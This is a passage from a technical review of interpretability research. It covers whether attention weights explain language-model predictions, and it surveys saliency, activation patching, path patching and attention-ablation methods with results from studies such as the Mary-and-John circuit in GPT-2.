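The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. "Simple" refers to the network that processes each word separately.

| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, uniform weights | Simple, uniform weights | Simple, its own learned weights | Simple, LSTM's weights | Simple, adversary's weights |
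|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST (film-review sentences) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

Replacing the learned attention weights with uniform ones lowered the LSTM's score by less than 0.01 on SST and on both news datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news datasets, commenting that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Across models trained with different random seeds, attention on SST stayed much the same, but attention for patients without diabetes varied widely. An adversary's ability to vary it there too therefore means little.

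Wiegreffe and Pinter's best evidence that attention isn't arbitrary comes from giving a simple network the attention weights learned by an LSTM. On all four datasets, the network did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights usually made it much worse. The exception was the Anemia dataset, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to a few highly predictive words and to the adversary's weights being closer to the original ones.

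But the trained adversary also supports Jain and Wallace. On IMDb, one adversary's attention differed from the original model's by 0.405 on average, yet it scored 0.906, about the same as the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that researchers can manipulate attention without changing predictions much, though less freely than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search suggested.

Neither of the last two tests shows what attention did inside the original LSTM. The borrowed weights show that the LSTM attends to useful words, which could be true even if its predictions depended little on the weights. The adversary is a different model with its own hidden states, so it shows that two models can reach the same predictions while attending differently. Finding out how much the original model relied on its weights requires changing them in that model, as Jain and Wallace did.

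### Using saliency methods instead

Bastings and Filippova argue that most people in this debate want to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, usually so that a developer can understand the model. Saliency methods are designed to identify those words. One method multiplies the gradient for a word by the word's input vector. The gradient alone measures how sensitive the prediction is to the word, and the product estimates how much the word contributed. Another blanks out the word and measures the change in the prediction.

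Bastings and Filippova see no good argument for using attention to show a model developer which input words matter most to a prediction. Input saliency methods, such as those based on gradients, account for the whole computation from the input to the prediction, while attention weights describe one point in it, where each position may already hold information from many words. Computing gradients takes only one extra backward pass through the network.

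They admit that saliency has problems as well. Removing a word produces a text unlike those the model trained on, so the prediction may change because the text is strange and not because the word was important. A score for each word also explains a prediction only in a narrow sense. In the museum example, a saliency method might show that "closes on Mondays" and "today is Monday" both contributed to the answer "no", but it would not show whether the model had put the two together.

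More recent tests on language models make the choice between attention and gradients less clear. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each text, it kept the 20% of tokens that attention or gradients ranked highest, removed the rest and measured how much of the original prediction remained. It then repeated this with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. On short film-review sentences, the tokens chosen by attention beat the random sets more often than those chosen by gradients in all seven models. In Qwen 2.5, for example, they did so in 68.4% of comparisons, against 55.4% for gradients. Across all the English tests that deleted tokens, the chosen tokens did worse than random ones in 18 of 56 cases, and most of those cases involved gradients.

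The result can also depend on how the experimenter removes words. When Basu and Chakraborty tested Llama 3.2 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention won 86.4% of comparisons if they deleted the other tokens, but only 42.6% if they replaced them with words from other examples. Gradients won about 83 to 84% with either method.

### What carries over to transformers

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the original dispute was mostly about encoder models doing classification, a very different task from a chatbot writing an answer. Bastings and Filippova report Vashishth and colleagues' finding that random attention weights hardly affect text classification, whereas uniform weights badly damage machine translation. The small effects in LSTM classifiers are therefore no reason to expect small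 effects in a transformer, where information moves between tokens only through attention.

However, one of Jain and Wallace's points holds for transformers too, and in an exact form. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that different attention weights can give a head precisely the same output. Suppose a head attends to n tokens. Write what it would copy from each one as a row of a matrix T, and write its attention weights as a row vector a. The head's output is then aT. Adding a change c to the weights leaves the output the same, and keeps the weights summing to 1, if

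cT = 0 and the entries of c sum to 0

If the head's value vectors have d entries, the rows of T span at most d dimensions. This leaves at least n − d − 1 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. The softmax makes every weight positive, so the weights stay positive after a small enough step in any of these directions. In BERT, an earlier transformer that reads text in both directions, d is 64. For a text of 128 tokens, each head's weights at each position can therefore change in at least 63 such directions. Because the head's output stays the same, so does everything the model computes from it.

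Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect and studying the remainder, which they call effective attention. Effective attention can include negative numbers, so its values can't be read as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version that stays positive and sums to 1. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) uses a stricter definition that counts alternative weights only if the head could have computed them. This is close to Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to detached weights.

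Attention weights can have a large effect on a head's output even when different weights would give the same output. In the earlier worked example, the three tokens have weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and values of 1, 1 and −1. Swapping the first two weights leaves the output the same, so the proof's claim that the weights are not unique holds here. But the output depends entirely on the third weight, which is the smallest. It always equals 1 minus twice that weight, which is why raising the weight reduced the output so sharply.

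So if a different attention pattern produces the same output, we can't infer a unique cause from the learned pattern, but the learned weights may still have had an effect. For example, a different pattern that also leads the model to say that the museum is shut may attend to the full stop after the rule about Mondays, where earlier layers had already copied the rule. The model could still depend completely on getting the rule from somewhere.

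According to Bastings and Filippova, Grimsley and colleagues also object that attention can't be a causal explanation, because nobody can change it while keeping the rest of the network the same. This is less of a problem in Jain and Wallace's LSTMs, where the hidden states come before the attention layer and stay fixed. It is more serious in a transformer, where editing one head also changes what later heads attend to. Freezing the later attention weights removes some of these side effects, but the later values still change.

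### Weighting attention by what the head copies

Whether a weight matters depends on the vector it multiplies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the two together. In the notation of the worked example, a head adds αᵢⱼvⱼWₒ to position i from token j, and they take the length of that vector:

αᵢⱼ · ‖vⱼWₒ‖

They applied this to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT gives a lot of attention to the marker that separates two passages, but the vectors its heads copy from the marker are short, so the marker contributes little. The correlation between attention weight and the length of the copied vector was −0.69 for these markers and −0.06 for ordinary words. BERT also copies shorter vectors from very common words, but its attention weights show no such pattern.

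Kobayashi and colleagues then tested the measure on a German-to-English translation model. The model's attention from the English words it writes to the German words it reads should show which words translate which. They compared the most attended German word for each English word with alignments made by people. The best layer had an error rate of 29.8% using weights alone and 25.0% using the lengths as well, compared with 28.4% for a standard alignment program. The weights alone had therefore already found most of the alignments in that layer.

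The correction makes the most difference for attention sinks, which have large weights and short vectors, but it ignores the direction of the vectors. In the worked example all three values have length 1, so the correction leaves the weights unchanged and still ranks the third token last. Even a long vector in an unusual direction may not influence the answer if no later layer uses it. Norm-weighted attention estimates how much a head writes from each token, which can differ from how much that token affects the model's answer.

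### Recent comparisons with causal effects

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, compared attention with causal effect in small two-layer transformers trained to tell elliptic curves of rank 0 from those of rank 1. An elliptic curve is a kind of cubic equation, and its rank measures how plentiful its rational solutions are. The models received a list of 128 numbers for each curve, a₁ to a₁₂₈. An extra token at the start collects information from the list, and the model predicts the rank from that token. Averaged over 50 trained models, accuracy was 98.7% on rank-0 curves and 99.5% on rank-1 curves.

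Konda measured causal effect using activation patching on one representative model. Konda ran the model on a rank-1 curve, replaced the residual-stream vector at one position with the vector from a rank-0 curve, and measured how far this moved the output towards the rank-0 result. The table compares the average effect over 200 pairs of curves with the attention from the extra token to each position in one first-layer head.

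| Position | Attention weight | Share of the output gap closed by patching |
|---|---|---|
| a₃₁ | under 0.01 | 3.4% |
| a₁₃ | 0.095 | 3.1% |
| a₁₉ | 0.029 | 2.2% |
| a₇ | 0.069 | 1.8% |
| a₁₁ | 0.101 | under 1% |

Positions with prime numbers determine the rest of the list, and the attention weights broadly reflected this, with 198 of the 200 first-layer heads in the 50 models attending more to primes. But the weights were a poor guide to which primes mattered. The position with the largest effect, a₃₁, received almost no attention, while a₁₁ received more attention than any other position in the table and had little effect.

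The comparison is a little biased against attention weights, though. The weights come from one of four heads in the first layer, while patching captures whatever passes through all of them, so another head may have carried a₃₁'s influence. Patching results also depend on how much the two curves differ at a position, which an attention weight doesn't measure. Every effect in the table is small, because the model uses evidence from many positions. Konda's result is a good reason not to infer a position's importance from a single head's weights, but it doesn't show that a₃₁ influenced the prediction without attention.

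In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) studied attention over layers rather than tokens. In a model with attention residuals, softmax weights set how much each layer draws on each earlier stage, replacing the plain sum in a standard residual stream. Javadov tested a 0.6-billion-parameter model that groups its 28 layers into blocks. The model had to look up a key's value in a short list and choose it from four options.

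Javadov sorted the earlier stages into four groups: the original token embeddings, the most recent finished block, older finished blocks, and the block still in progress. Javadov then blocked one group at a time, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and measured the average drop in the log-probability of the correct answer. The model's attention and MLP parts have separate weights.

| Source | Share of weight, attention parts | Cost of blocking | Share of weight, MLP parts | Cost of blocking |
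|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 19.5% | 0.13 | 22.8% | 6.38 |
| Most recent finished block | 9.9% | 0.02 | 8.5% | 0.06 |
| Older finished blocks | 36.8% | 1.89 | 8.3% | −0.19 |
| Block in progress | 33.8% | 2.44 | 60.3% | 1.25 |

The embeddings have a similar share of the weight in both parts of the model, but blocking them does about fifty times as much damage in the MLPs. The shares roughly predict the order of the effects, since only the top two sources trade places in each part, but they are a poor guide to the size of each effect.

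Javadov also ran the test on an ordinary model with these weights added after training by a fixed formula. The formula gave 84% of the weight to the block in progress. Blocking that source worsened performance by 8.24, while blocking any other had almost no effect. The weights matched the effects of blocking well, although they were the same for every input and the model had learned none of them. So such a match doesn't show that a model has learned to direct information. The main result comes from one trained model that answered only 54% of the questions correctly. The rescaling also lets other sources fill in for a blocked one, so blocking a source that the model normally uses may have little effect.

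These results don't make attention weights useless as evidence. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found a way to predict from them which parts of a prompt influence a language model's response. The usual shortcut is to average the weights over all heads, which worked poorly in one of their models, Phi-3.5-mini. They instead gave each head its own coefficient:

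score of a source = Σ (coefficient of head h × attention from head h to the source)

They learned the coefficients by blocking attention to random parts of each of 2,000 prompts, 32 times per prompt, and measuring how the probability of the response changed. The resulting scores predicted the effect of removing text about as well as methods that run dozens of new removals for every prompt. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions also worked on other tasks. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses the attention of individual heads in the same way to predict which regions of an image a model relies on.

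Attention weights contain information about which text influences an answer, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed about 64,000 runs of the model to learn which heads to use. A high coefficient shows that a head's attention tracks the text that matters, but not that the head carries that text to the answer, because each removal in their training data hid the text from every head at once.

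## The case for tracing causal paths between components

To learn whether an attention head carries information from a piece of text to the answer, a researcher has to intervene on that head and on the path from it to the answer. People who hold this third position think that neither attention plots nor changed answers can settle what a model's reasoning depends on. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) similarly argue in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* that finding information in a model's hidden vectors doesn't show that the model uses it.

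The onlooker in the museum example would have to name the components along the supposed pathway, interfere with the connections between them, and check that each connection has the predicted effect.

### Direct and indirect effects

The method comes from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians use to find out how a treatment produces its effect. Vig and colleagues illustrate it in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) with a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, the mediator, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug's direct effect is the effect it would have if patients took only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Its indirect effect is what would happen if patients didn't take the drug but took as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

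In a language model, the treatment is a change to the prompt, and the mediator is an internal component such as a head. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, but a researcher can rerun a model on one prompt with any combination of internal values. Let Y(x, m) be some measure of the output when the model reads prompt x and the mediator has the value m, and let M(x) be the value the mediator normally takes on prompt x. Changing the prompt from x to x′ then has these effects:

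Total effect: Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

Direct effect: Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x))

Indirect effect: Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

The direct and indirect effects don't have to add up to the total, because the mediator may matter more on one prompt than on the other.

Vig and colleagues applied this to gender stereotypes in GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019. One prompt was "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits if "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" fits if "she" is the farmer. Their measure Y was the probability the model gave to "was screaming" divided by the probability it gave to "was caring". They changed "she" to "he" and expressed each effect as a fraction of the original Y, so an effect of 0.25 means that Y rose by a quarter.

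The mediators were the attention weights of individual heads. To measure a head's indirect effect, Vig and colleagues ran the model on the "she" prompt but gave that head the weights it had on the "he" prompt. As in the search-head experiment, the model produced the new pattern itself.

The total effect in GPT-2 small was 0.25. Swapping the weights of just 10 well-chosen heads had as much effect as swapping all 144, and the first six chosen were in the fifth and sixth of the model's 12 layers. One influential head attended from the pronoun to the stereotypical person, and another attended to the other person. In every version of GPT-2 except the smallest, more of the effect passed through attention than around it. The rest may have come from the pronoun itself, since "he" might make "was caring" less likely regardless of the earlier words in the sentence.

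Many of the other 134 heads pushed the ratio the other way. Vig and colleagues also left out prompts on which the pronoun had a small or reversed effect. With those prompts included, the total effect in GPT-2 small was only 0.12.

### Activation patching

The mediator doesn't have to be a set of attention weights. Activation patching, which Konda used on the elliptic-curve models, works with any internal value. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure as three runs:

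1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its internal values.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the output of one component with the value stored in the first run.

If the third run makes "Paris" more likely, the component carries something that matters to the answer. Researchers often measure this with the logit difference, or LD. Here the logits are the raw scores that the model turns into next-token probabilities, not the attention logits inside a head. The logit difference is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome", and the patching effect is

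(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and a value of 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer.

In the museum example, the corrupted prompt could change the closing day to Tuesday, which makes the correct answer yes. A researcher could then replace one head's output with its output from the Monday prompt and see whether the answer moves towards no. If it did, the researcher would know that the head's output affects the answer, but not how. The head might have raised the probability of "no" directly, or it might have changed where a later head attends.

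### Path patching

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to separate these possibilities. It measures how much a sending head matters through its connection to one receiver, which can be a later head or the final output. Given an original prompt and an altered one, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store all the internal values.
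2. Run the original prompt again. Give the sender the output it had on the altered prompt, and freeze every other head's output at its original value. Record the input that the receiver would now get.
3. Run the original prompt once more, and give the receiver the recorded input. Let everything after the receiver compute normally, and measure the change in the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads in the second step blocks every path from the sender to the receiver that passes through a third head. The MLPs are still recomputed, so a "direct" path can include them.

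Wang and colleagues test the paths into a receiving head's queries, keys and values separately. To test the path into the query, they replace only the receiver's query in the third step. The sender can then affect the receiver only by changing where the receiver attends. If they replace only the value, the receiver's attention weights stay the same and only the content it copies can change.

### A circuit of 26 heads

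Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary", the name that appears only once. The model scored the right name above the repeated one in 99.3% of cases, with an average logit difference of 3.56. They made the altered prompts by replacing the names with three unrelated ones, so no name appeared twice.

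"Interpretability in the Wild" started from the model's output and worked backwards. Three attention heads had a large positive direct effect on the output. These "name mover" heads gave an average of 59% of their attention to "Mary", the correct answer, and they copy whatever name they attend to.

Path patching into the name movers' queries led to four earlier heads, which Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads. These attend mainly to the second "John", and their output steers the name movers' attention away from that name. When Wang and colleagues patched this connection, the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John". Patching into the values of the S-inhibition heads then led to even earlier heads that detect the repeated name. An attention plot would have shown where the name movers attend, but it might suggest that these heads alone determine who should receive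 the drink.

The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the repeated name and one for the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the signals by patching in these heads' outputs from other sentences, such as one where Mary and John had swapped places. The table shows the resulting logit difference, which is negative when "John" has a higher logit than "Mary".

| | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
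|---|---|---|
| Original name signal | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name signal | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed name signal | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The position signal matters more than the name signal. Reversing both makes the name movers attend to "John", and the model then prefers "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". This experiment connects a change in attention to an identified step in a procedure, although the procedure is only to drop the repeated name and output the other one.

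The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, the logit difference was still 87% of its original size. The circuit also suggested that repeating Mary's name, as well as John's, would confuse the model. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the share was only 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit.

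They also found that the circuit is incomplete. If it were complete, removing the same heads from it and from the whole model would do similar damage to both, but they searched for and found sets of heads for which the results differed by 3.09, nearly the whole original logit difference. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over their function, an example of self-repair.

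### Testing a whole set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Suppose a network has two layers, f₀ and f₁, and each adds its output to the residual stream. On input x it computes

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input appears four times, once for each path through the network, so a researcher can give each path its own copy:

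f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To test the claim that f₁ ignores what f₀ writes, the researcher replaces x₃ with a different input and leaves the other copies alone. If the claim is right, the output won't change.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues traced causal paths between components to check a standard explanation of induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model with such heads predicts "athan". According to the explanation, a first-layer head marks each token with the one before it, and an induction head in a later layer then attends to a token marked "N" and copies it.

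Under this explanation, an induction head's query should depend only on the current token, its key only on the head that marks previous tokens, and its value only on the token it copies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested these three claims in a two-layer model with no MLPs. On their scale, 0% is no better than assuming that the induction heads don't matter, and 100% means that the loss, a measure of prediction error, is unchanged on every example. The claims scored 48.7% for the query, 53.3% for the key and 64.1% for the value, but only 28.2% when tested together. Adding some paths through the other first-layer heads raised the combined score to 48.6%.

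So a pathway can exist and still explain less than half of what a head does on ordinary text. Likewise, finding one link in a reasoning pathway that behaves as predicted doesn't show that the link accounts for most of the effect.

### Making one circuit behave like another

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) give the clearest case of an attention edit that works through a named pathway, in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They first found a version of the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. The circuit had three inhibition heads, in layers 12 and 13, and a "negative mover" head in layer 19, which attends to the repeated name and lowers its probability.

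They then gave the model a different task. After one worked example, the prompt described three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the colour of one of them. The model always answered with one of the three colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Guessing randomly among the three would give 33%.

Path patching showed that the two tasks use mostly the same attention heads. Of the 32 heads that ranked in the top 2% on either task, 25 did so on both. Many of the same mover heads copy the answer, but the tasks differ in how those heads get information about what to copy. On the colour task, three "content gatherer" heads pass them information about which object the question concerns. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, which is close to guessing. Doing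 the same to random heads from the same layers left it at 49.9%.

The inhibition heads were also active on the colour task, but they didn't help. They spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the worked example, so their signal couldn't distinguish the correct colour from the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues predicted that if these heads attended only to the two wrong colours, the mover heads would attend less to those colours, as they do with "John". To test this, the researchers made the inhibition heads and the negative mover head split their attention equally between the two wrong colours at the position just before the answer.

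| Heads edited | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

With all four heads edited, the model made no new mistakes.

Accuracy alone would be weak evidence that the edit had repaired the model's reasoning. Merullo and colleagues had to know the right answer to decide where the heads should attend, so the edit gave the model information it had failed to compute. The negative mover head also lowers the probability of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at both wrong colours leaves the right one more probable than either of them, without any further step.

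The evidence for the inhibition heads is better, because Merullo and colleagues checked what happened in later layers. On questions the model originally answered correctly, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by an average of 8.7%, and their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. Their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Across all the unedited heads, those with the largest direct effect on the output in the earlier path patching also tended to change the most (rank correlation 0.69). The negative mover head comes too late to affect where the earlier mover heads attend, so the shift in their attention must have come from the inhibition heads.

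One of the inhibition heads also lowers the probability of colours directly, though Merullo and colleagues judged this effect too small to explain the improvement. Repeating the edit with the mover heads' attention frozen at its old values could show how much of the improvement passes through those heads. If accuracy fell back to about 50%, the predicted pathway would account for nearly all of the improvement.

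Even without that test, this result supports the third claim about an edit more strongly than the steering results in earlier sections do. Merullo and colleagues drew on a different task to predict which later heads would change, and those heads changed in the predicted direction.

### Retrieving an answer or working it out

The tasks so far need only a step or two. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that write a long chain of thought get their answers from that reasoning or from memory. They retrained models to memorise wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Separately, they added a misleading hint to the end of a model's reasoning, such as a remark that a reliable expert suggests B. When the hint and the memorised answer were different wrong options, R1-Llama-8B gave the hinted answer 37.8% of the time and the memorised answer 38.1% of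 the time.

To find heads involved in this choice, they trained a simple classifier on each head's output to predict which influence had won. The best classifiers came from heads in layers 12 to 16. They then patched the outputs of the top 5% of heads between the original model and the retrained one, using maths and logic questions on which the retraining had worked.

| Patch | Top 5% of heads | Random heads |
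|---|---|---|
| Original model's outputs into the retrained model: original answer returns | 87.2% | 5.3% |
| Retrained model's outputs into the original model: memorised wrong answer appears | 89.5% | 2.1% |

Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that these heads control the competition between reasoning and retrieval. The heads clearly have a large effect on the answer, but a simpler explanation could be that a head's output already contains the answer. If a head's output in the original model contains "B", copying it into the retrained model could make that model answer "B" without changing how it reaches answers.

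Patching between two questions with different answers would help separate these explanations. If a head signals "use the reasoning", patching it should make the retrained model return to the correct answer to its own question. If the head carries an answer, patching it should make the model give the other question's answer. The comparison with random heads would also be fairer if they came from the same middle layers. Because the patches replaced the heads' outputs rather than their attention weights, they don't show whether a change in attention was involved.

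### The choice of prompt and measure

Patching results also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Some replace a key word with a similar one, as in the Colosseum example, and others add random noise to the word's vector. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual questions in GPT-2 XL. An earlier study had used noise and concluded that a group of MLP layers in the early middle of the model was especially important. With noise, Zhang and Nanda also found a peak in importance at those layers, but it was two to five times as high as with word replacement, where it hardly stood out.

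Zhang and Nanda also tried to rediscover the heads in the Mary-and-John circuit by patching one head at a time. When they measured the probability of the right name, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads with word replacement and two with noise. They found one of the three name movers with replacement, while noise revealed none and made one helpful head look harmful. They recommend replacing words because they suspect that noise gives the model inputs unlike those it was trained on, which disrupts its normal mechanisms.

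The results also depend on how the output is measured. With word replacement, measuring probability detected only one of the two heads that push against the right name, while measuring the logit difference detected both. When the right name already has a probability near zero, a harmful head can't lower it much further but can still lower the logit difference.

Whether a head matters therefore depends on which inputs are compared. In the museum example, changing Monday to Tuesday in the rule tests whether a component carries information about the closing day. Replacing the rule with a sentence about parking would also remove any mention of closing, so a component could look important just because it responds to the word "closes".

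### When effects don't add up

Patching one component at a time can mislead even with well-chosen prompts. Suppose two heads each send a signal of 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the model gives the right answer, scored as 1, if it gets a signal from either head. Removing either head's signal alone changes nothing, because the other head's signal is still there. Each head therefore has a measured effect of 0, even though removing both signals has an effect of 1.

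Now suppose the model needs both signals. Removing either one lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each head has an effect of 1. The separate effects sum to 2, but removing both signals lowers the score by only 1.

The results are reversed if the researcher starts from the corrupted prompt and restores one signal at a time.

| | Remove one head's signal | Restore one head's signal | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
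| Either head is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both heads are needed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The museum example is of the second kind, because the answer "no" depends on both the rule about Mondays and the fact that today is Monday. Removing one premise at a time could make each seem responsible for the whole answer, while restoring one at a time could make it seem that neither contributes.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that this problem is built into activation patching. They define an interaction term for any component:

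interaction = effect of removing it − effect of restoring it

This interaction is −1 for each head when either is enough, and +1 when both are needed. In general, it measures how much a component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Information in a transformer can always bypass any single component, because the residual stream carries it past every head. The interaction is zero if the later layers just add the two contributions, but a trained model's later layers usually do something more complicated.

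In the Mary-and-John circuit, restoring one of the name movers raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Removing the same head lowered it by only 0.294, which ranked it twelfth by removal effect. Removing the heads that detect the repeated name did damage, but restoring any one of them had almost no effect, because each depends on other heads that were still processing a prompt with no repeated name.

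Groups of heads interact too. Replacing the outputs of all 26 heads in the circuit with their values on the altered prompt lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but doing this to all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The other heads shift the output towards the right name while the circuit is working and towards the wrong name once it isn't. Checking every combination is impractical, since 26 heads alone form about 67 million groups.

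Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that a component's interaction with the rest of the model is small when the two prompts produce similar internal values. This helps explain why Vig and colleagues found that the separate effects of attention heads nearly added up to their joint effect. Their prompts differed by a single pronoun, and the sum was within about 11% of the joint effect in every version of GPT-2. When they patched individual neurons in GPT-2 small, using prompts that replaced a word like "nurse" with "man", the separate effects summed to 4.0, while the joint effect was 112.3.

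Using very similar prompts is therefore only a partial solution, and it can hide parts of a circuit. On the Mary-and-John task, removing and restoring heads gave similar rankings when the altered prompt swapped the two names (a correlation of 0.919), but quite different ones when it used three unrelated names (0.509). With swapped names, however, ranking by removal would have left all four of the circuit's induction heads out of the top 26, including one that ranked second with unrelated names. The original and swapped prompts both repeat a name, so comparing them can't reveal everything the model does to detect the repetition.

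## What removing attention shows about whether it is needed

Removing attention to a rule doesn't by itself show whether the model was reasoning from it. Suppose a researcher stops the model in the museum example from attending to the rule about Mondays. If the model still answers no, it may still be using the rule, because information about the rule may have reached the answer by another route. If the answer changes to yes, the edit may have disrupted something unrelated to the inference, or the attention may have been supporting a shortcut, such as a link between "closes" and "no".

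### What replaces the missing attention

Researchers can ablate a whole attention head in several ways. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, which also removes any constant part that later layers rely on regardless of the prompt. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many prompts. This keeps the constant part, but the head may never produce that average on any single prompt. Resample ablation uses the head's output on a different prompt. That output is realistic, but it carries information from the other prompt, so the result depends on which prompt the researcher picks. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) instead makes a head attend equally to every token available to it, so the head still copies information but no longer selects which tokens to copy from.

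Attention knockout removes single connections instead. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) used it to study how models complete prompts like "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The researchers took about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, and stopped the final position from attending to the subject, "Beats Music", in several neighbouring layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt cut it by 35 to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues concluded that the final position first takes in the relation (here, ownership) and then extracts the answer from the subject.

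They also found that early MLP layers contribute most to gathering facts about the subject at its last token. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, the early attention layers contribute more than the MLPs at that position.

A knockout tests only whether information moves directly between the chosen positions in the chosen layers. If an early layer has already copied the rule about Mondays to the word "today", blocking the final position from attending to the rule will not reveal this indirect route.

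Knockout always rescales the remaining weights, but a researcher who deletes weights after the softmax has to decide whether to do so. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, worked out how far each choice moves a head's output. Let M be the share of attention that the head keeps, μₖ the weighted average of the values it keeps, and μ𝒹 the weighted average of the values it loses. The original output minus the edited output is then:

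Deletion only: (1 − M)·μ𝒹

Deletion and rescaling: (1 − M)·(μ𝒹 − μₖ)

In the earlier worked example, three tokens had weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Deleting the third token leaves M = 0.910, and the resulting error depends on the tokens' values.

| Values | Original output | Deletion only | Error | Deletion and rescaling | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.910 | 0.090 | 1 | 0 |
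| 1, 1, 0 | 0.910 | 0.910 | 0 | 1 | −0.090 |
| 1, 1, −1 | 0.820 | 0.910 | −0.090 | 1 | −0.180 |

Rescaling removes the error when the deleted token resembles the others, and doubles it when the deleted token has the opposite value. The middle row is like an attention sink, whose value is close to zero. If a sink held 80% of a head's attention, deleting it without rescaling would barely change the head's output, while rescaling would multiply every other token's contribution by five.

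Whether the remaining attention weights are rescaled after deletion can change a study's conclusions. Mudarisov and colleagues kept only the most attended tokens for every head at every position, and measured how many were needed to keep the rise in the model's prediction loss within 5%. Gemma-7B needed 226 tokens without rescaling, but only 7 with it. Qwen-2.5-7B needed 33 and 15, and Mistral-7B needed 14 and 8. The two sets of runs may have used different passages of text, but that is unlikely to explain a gap as large as Gemma's. Most of the 219 extra tokens in Gemma-7B probably kept the output at its usual size rather than supplying information the model lacked.

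Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, designed an ablation around attention sinks to find out why models complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" with "frog". On 648 prompts of this kind, six models with around 7 billion parameters preferred the correct answer 45 to 58% of the time, compared with 92 to 97% on matching prompts without the negation.

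To switch off a head, Zhou and colleagues let the current token attend only to itself and the first token. These two tokens already received 64 to 80% of the final position's attention on average, so the edit should keep most heads close to their normal range. They acknowledge that the code is the same as for knocking out every other token, but they chose where the head would attend instead.

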